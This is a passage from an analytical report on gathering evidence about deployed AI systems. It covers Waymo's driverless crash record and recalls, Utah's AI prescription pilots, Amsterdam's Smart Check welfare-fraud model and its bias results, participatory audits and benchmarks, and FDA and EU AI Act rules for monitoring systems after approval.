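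Observing 500 patients also reveals little about rare harm. If a prescribing mistake seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing a case among the first 500 would be only 5%. Ruling out a rate that high would require observing about 30,000 patients without a case.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If they found no errors in the first 250, the upper limit on the error rate for that class would be 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a good record on blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of reliability on diabetes drugs.

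### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo now has almost the mileage that seemed out of reach in 2016. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, all in and around five cities. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences Waymo published, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

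| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The reduction varies greatly by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. But it had 88 front-to-rear crashes, only 48% below the 169 expected. The counts include every crash regardless of fault.

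Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. Reaching 275 million miles would not be enough by itself, because the rule of three requires a record without deaths, and the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes freeway driving, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison.

The human figures come from police reports. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. It also assumes that police reports miss 32% of human injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, where the reductions are at least as large, so under-reporting is unlikely to explain the result. The human average includes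 drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat.

Waymo has published its method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023 and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. The current rate is 0.67. The earlier figure rests on only three crashes and is compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 1.2, so the difference does not show that the cars got worse. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and separated 11 types of crash. The insurer Swiss Re, in a study with Waymo, examined liability claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human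 drivers. Waymo took part in all these studies, but outsiders can check the crash comparison because the company publishes the data.

### Recalls and investigations

Over the same period, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, dealt with a series of faults in Waymo's software.

- In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists 12 citations and says that Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.
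- In April 2026, an empty car entered a flooded road in Texas. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, as reported in ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026).
- In November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and one for responding wrongly to police directing traffic. They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company had finished the police update but was still working on a fix for closed lanes.

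NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries.

These faults are compatible with a low crash rate, because Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed lanes. Its crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it would have excluded any crash caused by the freeway fault. A low injury rate is good evidence about the hazards that cars meet every day, such as other drivers at intersections, but much weaker evidence about rare situations in which a single mistake could kill several children.

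### Old software and other cities

The rule of three counts every trial equally, which is reasonable only if the system and its surroundings have not changed. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions, and it adds that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives a total of 127 million miles up to September 2025, so Waymo drove about 144 million miles, or 53% of the current total, in the following nine months.

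The main result would hold without the data from before those nine months. Even if all three serious crashes had happened during the nine months, the reduction would still be about 90%, with a lower limit of roughly 70%.

A claim about one release is harder to support. At the recent pace of about 3.7 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would need four weeks without a serious crash to show that a new release was no worse than human drivers. It would need about 37 weeks without one to show that the release was less than twice as dangerous as Waymo's past average, and Waymo would probably have replaced the release by then.

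Miles driven before a software update are useful evidence only about abilities the update did not change. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* traces the school-bus fault to software released from 20 August 2025. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA investigates autonomous Waymo rides after illegal school bus passing*, but those miles could not have revealed a fault introduced in August.

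A similar question arises with evidence from other cities. The table applies the rule of three, or its equivalent for one or two failures, to serious crashes in each city.

| City | Million miles | Serious crashes | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
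| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists Atlanta as having 100% fewer serious crashes, but the local record alone is too short to show that the cars are safer than human drivers there. That conclusion depends on results from other cities. Waymo's injury rate seems to carry over fairly well between cities, ranging only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five cities, whereas the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. The percentage reduction carries over less well because it depends heavily on how local people drive.

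None of the five cities gets much snow, so the 271 million miles are no help in judging how the cars would cope with a northern winter. Local rules and habits matter too. School districts in Austin and Atlanta reported bus violations, while the Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had documented none. The cars may have behaved differently in Los Angeles, or the districts may differ in how closely they watch their buses.

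### Ways round the shortage of evidence

Simulation can produce dangerous situations much faster than driving on real roads does. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This kind of test assumes that simulated road users react as real ones would. It also draws on crashes that humans had, so it can't reveal kinds of mistake that only the software makes.

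Milder events are more common than deaths and can serve as a proxy for them, as disengagements once did, but only if the ratio of mild to severe events is known and stable. In Waymo's human benchmark, about 5.7% of injury crashes are serious. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but there were three. This is probably because nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The proxy made Waymo's cars look more dangerous than they were, but it would have made them look safer in the case of the school buses, where there were no minor collisions to reveal the danger.

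A structured safety argument, or safety case, combines tests, design analysis and driving data. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list about system safety, criticises Kalra and Paddock for starting from ignorance, since nobody would build a car without taking precautions. Its question is how much driving adds to the confidence that people already have. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car has a tenth of the death rate of human drivers and think there is a 10% chance that it has the same rate. About 76 million miles without a death would reduce their doubt to 5%. If they had started with even odds, they would need about 300 million. A million miles would hardly change their confidence in either case. The argument therefore depends on whether the initial 90% was justified and whether the engineers thought of every important hazard, which is not certain even with a safety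 case, since Waymo had one before its cars drove into floodwater.

Staged expansion limits the number of people exposed while evidence accumulates. If n uses have passed without failure, the expected number of failures in the next m uses could be as high as 3m/n. After 100 prescriptions without an error in Utah, the next 400 patients could receive about 12 wrong ones. To keep that figure at one or below, each stage could be only a third as large as all the use before it. Few companies would accept such slow growth, but a faster schedule is defensible only if failures are mild, reversible or quickly noticed. Staged expansion also assumes that the early stages include the conditions of the later ones, since even a hundred thousand rides in dry weather do not show how often failures will occur in rain.

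### The risk in the meantime

Advocates of testing before release object that the people exposed to an unproven system often had no say. In Austin, much of the risk from Waymo's rides fell on children crossing the road, who were not the passengers. The city's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils were travelling to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it would comply. The district said that Waymo had refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

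Advocates of learning in use reply that waiting also hurts people who had no say in the decision. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Human drivers would be expected to have about 55 more serious crashes than Waymo's cars did over the same 271 million miles. The argument is weak because it requires knowing that the cars are at least slightly safer when the release begins, and the 5-billion-mile estimate shows how hard that is to establish for deaths. Waymo's record supports the decision to release its cars better than any evidence available beforehand could have.

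In Utah, patients choose to take part, but the risk to them grows as oversight loosens. For the first 100 cases, Nolla pays for a physician to check each prescription in advance. After that, a patient may already have the wrong cream when the physician sees the record. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm and specifies that the state does not endorse the technology. Compensation can help an injured patient only if somebody connects the injury to the prescription.

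Utah's medical licensing board wanted the Doctronic pilot suspended. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the state's AI policy office called each agreement "a controlled test" and said physicians were still reviewing every refill. That review was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it will not justify the later phases, in which most refills go out unreviewed. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the state wanted innovators to proceed without waiting years for the government.

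Waymo's low injury rate is a strong argument against taking its cars off surface streets altogether, but a poor one against keeping them away from school buses for a few hours a day, since most of the safety benefit comes from driving elsewhere. According to NHTSA, Waymo responded to the flood in Texas the same day by restricting where and when its cars could drive, while it was still developing a permanent fix. A similar restriction around schools would have meant fewer rides for the company, but it would have spared the children most of the risk while Waymo found out whether its update worked.

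## Who decides what counts as failure and as evidence?

Austin's school district could ask Waymo to keep its cars away from pupils, but the company made the decision. Most people affected by an AI system are in a similar position, because developers and deployers usually define failure, choose the tests and decide how good is good enough. Advocates of participation want stakeholders to share those decisions, as CIRCLE and FRAME propose.

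Suppose a benefits office uses a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, and testers check 1,000 of its answers. Thirty are wrong. Another 70 are correct, but the claimants can't use them because they are in a language they can't read or a format their phones can't open. The office counts only the wrong answers as failures and calls the chatbot 97% reliable, while a claimants' group also counts the unusable ones and gets 90%.

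More testing would not reconcile the two figures, but claimants could change the outcome at five points:

1. They can help define failure, which moves the figure from 97% to 90%.
2. They can help choose whom and what to test. Suppose 200 of the answers went to people who need another language or format, and all 70 unusable answers were among them. If wrong answers were spread evenly, these claimants got a usable, correct answer only 62% of the time. Testers who asked every question in the majority language would have found none of the 70.
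3. They can report problems. If half the people with a wrong answer complain, but only a tenth of those who can't read theirs, the office receives 15 complaints about wrong answers and seven about unusable ones. The rarer fault then looks twice as common.
4. They can help set the acceptable level. An office that requires 95% passes on its own definition and fails on the claimants'. Claimants might also demand a minimum for each group.
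5. They can have a say in stopping the system if it misses that level.

The office can reasonably defend its narrower definition because a wrong answer about benefit rules and a missing translation need different fixes. It could publish both rates, 3% wrong and 7% unusable, but it would still have to decide whether to judge the system against the 95% requirement using the 3% or the combined 10%.

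### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and according to a city official's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them justified. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the model learned from 3,400 past investigations and gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits.

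A wrong flag is one kind of failure, and the city wanted wrong flags to fall evenly on different groups. There are several ways to measure that. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
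| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

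That choice had a consequence for honest applicants. If b is the share of a group whose applications do need investigating, then

wrong flags per applicant = (1 − b) × wrong flags per applicant who did not need investigating.

When b differs between groups, the second and third measures can't both be equal across groups unless the model makes no wrong flags. The table implies that b was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. If wrong flags per applicant were equal, non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order would still be flagged about 1.3 times as often as their Dutch counterparts. Applicants might well have preferred the third measure, which is an honest applicant's risk of being wrongly flagged. The value of b is also open to dispute, because it depends on caseworkers' past judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

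The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which deployers rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Engineers then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had needed investigating, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones, and they did the reverse among the rest. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. However, the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and this gap, which the city had not tested for, widened after the change.

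### Results of the live pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model sent more people for investigation than the old process did and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

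The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. A model trained on such a mixture tends to give scores that are too high. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have corrected the excess by raising the threshold, but has no similar explanation for the reversed bias.

The city's version, in an account on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version deserves more weight on the number of wrong flags because they published the totals behind it. But they depended on the city to run their tests on the confidential records, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The journalists'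 two accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel. If the caseworkers did not, any comparison with the old method compares different applicants from different periods.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of men and 24.4% of women, chance would do so about one time in thirty. A pilot of this size could give reason to suspect a 22% difference but could not reliably confirm or rule it out.

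### What the clients' council changed

The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. Its members objected to treating age as a sign of risk, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data when, by their figure, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

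The city reduced the number of variables, dropped age and went ahead. The council therefore changed the model's inputs, but not the city's decision to try it on real applicants.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project, though the team wanted about 12 more months to refine it. He later told the city council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that political pressure was mounting. Earlier that month, Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had recommended stopping, and according to the city's account, elected councillors shared many of the clients' concerns. The clients' objections may have made it easier to stop, but the decision came 20 months after their letter and soon after the pilot, so the pilot results were probably the immediate cause.

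The Participation Council had warned of discrimination, and the pilot indicated who might suffer it. The council's other main objection was that profiling every applicant to catch a few is disproportionate. The pilot could not resolve that objection, because it would apply even to a model that did not discriminate at all.

Stopping Smart Check did not remove the bias either, because applications went back to caseworkers, who the city had found also wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process" and said that process had its own biases. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. Nobody would have measured the caseworkers' bias without the Smart Check project, and the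 city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

### Missing audits in the Global South

In much of the world, people who want to challenge an AI system lack the code, documents and results that Amsterdam's critics had. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. In India, Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the state of Telangana uses to match welfare records, but was denied access.

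One unreleased audit examined a Latin American model that scores 3.9 million children every month. Officials presented the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model actually predicted entry into a programme that separates children from their families. The model's developers had chosen that outcome because it was the easiest to predict. A low score for a child whose abuse never reached the authorities would therefore count as a correct prediction.

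The developers reported an AUROC of 0.94, but at the threshold in use the model caught only 73% of the children who were later separated. About three children in 1,000 were separated, and the system suggested alerts for the highest-scoring 5%. If those rates hold for all 3.9 million children, the model would flag about 195,000, of whom roughly 8,500 would be separated, so only about one alert in 23 would be right. It would also miss about 3,200 children who would be separated. A caseworker could not work out these error rates from the AUROC alone.

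The records held the least data on some of the children most likely to need help. Many migrant children lacked a national identification number, so they were probably under-represented. The model gave foreign children high scores less often than citizens. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left them out of training and testing. Indigenous children received higher scores than others even though the developers had deliberately excluded indigenous status. Other variables can stand in for an excluded one, which is also why dropping age from Smart Check would not have guaranteed equal treatment by age.

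By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank published an audit of Robot Laura, a system that predicts when patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. The auditors used 2,874 hospital records and found that, among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were right for 68% of the men it flagged and 39% of the women. Hospitals elsewhere can act on that result, but outsiders cannot tell whether the institutions that received the child-welfare audit acted on its findings.

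Galdon Clavell and Magaard wrote their study for Eticas, which carried out both audits and would benefit if funders paid for more of them. Outsiders also can't check the unreleased report. Even so, the small number of published audits is hard to dismiss, because governments and funders could easily increase it by publishing what they have.

Language also limits the evidence. Most test sets are in English or a few other widely used languages, so a system can pass every test available to its auditor and still fail in the dialect its users speak. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, propose benchmarks for more than 25 African languages. They also point to power cuts, which can stop a diagnostic tool while it is in use. A test in a well-equipped laboratory would miss such failures, much as tests on stored photographs missed the slow internet connections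 in Thai eye clinics.

A correct output also achieves little if nobody can act on it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give the example of a landslide warning, which helps only to the extent that the state can get it to a village and move people out. An evaluator who scored only the prediction would record a success even if the village never received the warning.

Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed showed any activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. They stress the shortage of computing power and institutions, and call for an African AI Safety Institute. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the root problem is money, because people learn to do audits when somebody pays for them. Their own audits were small and cheap. The two explanations are compatible because they concern different kinds of evaluation. Running large automated tests on the most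 advanced models takes a lot of computing power. Comparing a few thousand hospital alerts with patients' outcomes takes much less, but requires records and permission to use them.

### Samiksha, a health test built with its users

Some communities have begun to build tests of their own. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, describe Samiksha, an evaluation of health chatbots in India that ran from June to August 2025. It had three phases:

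- Researchers interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which already ran chatbots. They asked what people want to know and what a good answer requires.
- Fifteen paid workers then wrote or adapted questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, drawing on their own lives. Many of the questions involved stigma, family pressure or a lack of local services, which medical examination questions rarely cover.
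- The workers rated answers from three language models for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy, using scoring guides developed with the organisations. Language models rated the answers as well.

The automated judges were extremely stable but gave most answers similar scores. The workers' scores varied more and were more sensitive to nuances of language, missing information and subtle factual differences. A developer who relied only on the automated judges might conclude that several models were about equally good, even though the people using them would notice a difference.

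A wider spread of scores can also come from raters who are strict, lenient or careless, so it is not always better. If two workers' scores for the same answers rise and fall together, the spread probably reflects real differences between the answers. Even close agreement would not prove medical claims correct, because people can share a mistaken belief about health. Samiksha's workers were recruited for their knowledge of language and culture, so a doctor would still need to check the facts.

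The workers were 19 to 36 years old, all but one had gone to university, and all used chatbots regularly. They can judge whether an answer sounds natural in Malayalam, but their judgments are poor evidence of how a 70-year-old who has never used a chatbot would understand it. The civil-society organisations partly make up for this, because many of them work directly with poor and rural communities.

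### Objections to participation

Critics point out that organisations can consult people and then ignore them. Amsterdam overruled the clients' council, and even the elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) surveyed practitioners and found that 58% had involved typical end users. Although 32% reported that their system affected people who don't use it, only 11% had involved such people.

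IEAI (2025), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, concluded from a separate exercise with Amsterdam residents that organisers should set clear objectives so that participants know what their contribution can lead to. This avoids false hopes but gives them no power. A stronger arrangement would be to agree before a trial which results will end it and who can invoke that rule. Amsterdam's condition that the model must not discriminate worked roughly like this, except that the alderman alone decided when the model had failed to meet it.

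A veto for participants would have drawbacks too. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that any results would have persuaded the Participation Council to support Smart Check. If the council had vetoed the project at the outset, the city would have avoided wrongly investigating some people but would have learned nothing about its caseworkers' bias.

Another complaint is that participants don't represent the people they speak for. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and 15 people can't reflect all of their circumstances. The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly, according to the municipality's published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The rules for its successor set a target of at least six of up to 12 seats for clients or their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam,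 2025).

How much it matters that participants are representative depends on their task. A single claimant who can't open the chatbot's answer is enough to prove that the fault exists, even if that claimant is untypical. But small panels can miss faults. If a fault affects 5% of claimants, a random panel of 15 has only a 54% chance of including anyone who has met it, while a panel of 60 has a 95% chance. To estimate how common the fault is, or what level of it claimants as a whole would accept, the office needs a representative sample, not just a few committed volunteers.

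Participants may also want incompatible things. In Amsterdam, the change that helped migrants was followed by a wider gap for parents, so a panel with members from both groups might never have agreed on which model was fairer. Advocates of participation can reply that engineers who choose a fairness formula alone make the same trade-off without telling anyone. This is a good argument for publishing results for every group under several definitions of fairness. The city would still have to decide which group should bear more of the errors, and elected politicians are probably better placed to answer for that decision than engineers or a panel.

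Participants struggle most to find faults that don't show up in any one person's experience. An applicant under investigation in Amsterdam could not have known that the threshold was too low, nor could the family of a 17-year-old have known that the child-welfare model had not been trained on data about anyone that age. Finding such faults requires records, such as the five years of decisions by a public employment agency that *Applied and Filtered* (2026) used to look for disparities between groups at each stage of recruitment.

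Participants and analysts can divide this work. Parents could have asked Amsterdam to compare wrong flags for people with and without children, and an analyst could have run the comparison without showing anyone a private file, as the city later did for the journalists. People need to know that a system exists before they can ask such questions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) therefore began with a Dutch municipality's public register of algorithms to map a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. But registers can mislead if nobody corrects them. The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. It marks the model as out of use but still presents it as fairer and more effective than staff.

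### Whether participation finds more faults

There is little comparative evidence that participation improves detection. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) held a workshop where 16 queer AI specialists examined four types of system, including mental health chatbots and content moderation. The specialists worked in groups of four for half an hour and identified harms such as chatbot answers that treat queer identities as an illness. Pranav and colleagues say they did not compare the workshop with an ordinary audit, so they cannot show that it found anything a technical audit would have missed. The groups reached similar conclusions, but this may be because they all used the same structured worksheet.

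Other studies come closer to showing whether audits with participants find more faults, but they don't settle the question. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), on work with educators in Hawai'i, cites several cases in which users discovered problems that expert auditors had overlooked. These cases don't show how often users do this or how much they miss. Hamna and colleagues cite research by Hall and colleagues in which people from outside a region were more likely than locals to accept stereotyped depictions of it as representative. That research compared how different people judge outputs, but did not test whether an audit with participants finds more faults in a whole system. In *WeAudit* (2025), 15 of the 17 people who answered a follow-up survey said that auditing image generators had changed their awareness of AI's harms. Greater awareness may make people better at finding faults, but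 the survey did not measure that.

A direct test would not be difficult to design. Two teams, one of analysts and one of claimants, could audit the same chatbot separately with the same budget. Suppose the analysts find 40 faults, the claimants find 30, and ten are on both lists. Together they have found 60, a third of which only the claimants saw. Biologists who count animals by catching them twice use the overlap to estimate the total:

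N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts and m is the number in common. Here the estimate is 120 faults, so half would still be undiscovered. If 28 of the claimants' 30 faults were also on the analysts' list, the claimants would have added only two, and the estimated total would be about 43. The formula assumes that the analysts are no more or less likely to find a fault because the claimants found it. If each team is good at finding different kinds, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high, but the number that only one team found will still be correct.

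Someone would also have to decide which reports described real faults. If the analysts decided alone and excluded every report of an answer that was correct but unreadable, they would discard much of what the claimants had found.

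## Does the duty to check end at approval?

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after its pilot, but most AI systems that pass their tests stay in use for years. Regulators and buyers have to decide whether a system that has passed still needs checking. Approval can rest on a single examination, after which the developer can sell the system until it visibly fails, or it can last only while new evidence supports it. California already treats Waymo's permit in the second way, since it barred the company's cars from freeways after they had driven into construction zones.

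### One examination or many

Requiring approval before use protects people before the system is used on them, whereas monitoring finds a dangerous product partly by counting the people it has harmed. Approval also gives developers a fixed standard to meet and lets a small hospital with no statisticians rely on someone else's evaluation. Withdrawing a product is harder than refusing it at the start, because users come to depend on it. For that reason, the researchers who tested Epic's second sepsis model could not hide its alerts to run a silent trial.

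An approval review covers a product only as it is on one date. Suppose developers submit 100 products for approval and 20 are unsafe. Without a review, if monitoring took six months to catch each unsafe product, patients would face 120 product-months of unsafe use. A review that stops 16 of the 20 cuts this to 24. But if a tenth of the remaining sound products go wrong each year because of updates or drift, about 27% will have done so after three years (1 − 0.9³), and a regulator that checked only at approval would not know which.

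The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies mainly on reviewing medical devices before they are sold, as Sandalow, Adams and Loud explain in *FDA Oversight* (2025). Over 96% of AI devices come through a route called 510(k), according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Under 510(k), a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a clinical trial.

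The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study of 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. A fault that appears within months was probably present at approval, so the finding supports stricter approval checks at least as much as longer monitoring. The long-run share of recalls within a year is probably lower than 43%, because many of the devices were so new that only early recalls had had time to happen.

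Few people defend either approach on its own. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), for example, calls validation before sale necessary but not sufficient for AI, since some faults take time to show. The harder disagreement is about cost. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that regulating products over their whole lifecycle raises barriers to entry and concentrates the market for health care AI. This is plausible because much of the cost is fixed. A monitoring programme that costs $500,000 a year comes to $1,000 per hospital for a company with 500 hospital customers and $50,000 per hospital for a company with ten.

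### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires a check before sale and imposes duties that continue afterward. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who receives welfare benefits. Before sale, the developer (the "provider" in the Act) must show that the system meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment.

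Article 15 sets the requirement closest to reliability. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The developer must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The system must also cope as far as possible with errors and faults, both internal and in its surroundings, and the developer may use backups or fail-safe plans for this. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must limit the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

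Article 72 obliges the developer to keep collecting evidence. It must run a monitoring system in proportion to the risk, under a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Other articles share out the related work:

| Who | What they must do | With which data |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Article 15) | Design the system to perform consistently, and declare its accuracy | Test results and the metrics used |
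| Developer (Article 72) | Check throughout the system's lifetime that it still meets the requirements | Performance data from deployers and other sources |
| Deployer (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, watch how the system operates, and suspend it and alert the developer and the authorities if it appears to pose a risk | Input data under its control, and logs kept for at least six months |
| Developer (Article 73) | Report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days | Incident reports and its own investigation |

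Article 72 requires the developer to gather performance data, which deployers "may" provide, but it gives the developer no general right to demand data on outcomes, which is where it most needs help. Developers and deployers will have to settle much of this data sharing by contract. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants can count how many people its product rejected, but it can't tell whether the people hired did well unless employers share their records. Even with those records, nobody will know how the rejected applicants would have done.

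The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. A developer that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only once the European Commission has listed the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies responsible, missed their original 2025 deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only that October. Without a listed standard, a developer has to argue from the Act's general wording that, say, 92% accuracy is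 "appropriate" for its product, and a regulator has little to judge that argument against.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that an update to an approved product requires a new conformity assessment if it counts as a "substantial modification", unless the developer defined the change in advance and documented it in the original assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be. Requiring reassessment can discourage useful updates. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the paperwork and cost of reassessment under current EU law often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a model that never changes. This avoids the risk of a bad update, but it also prevents the developer from adjusting the model when a hospital's scanners or patients change.

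### Updates agreed in advance

The FDA has gone further in working out how a developer can obtain approval for changes it has not yet made. Its method is the predetermined change control plan, which the agency proposed in 2019 and Congress wrote into law in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. The plans are optional, and they cover only changes significant enough that they would generally need a new application. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a seminar for manufacturers, explains how they work:

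1. The developer describes each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach. It might plan to retrain a model on images from newer scanners, for instance.
2. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with the pass mark fixed beforehand.
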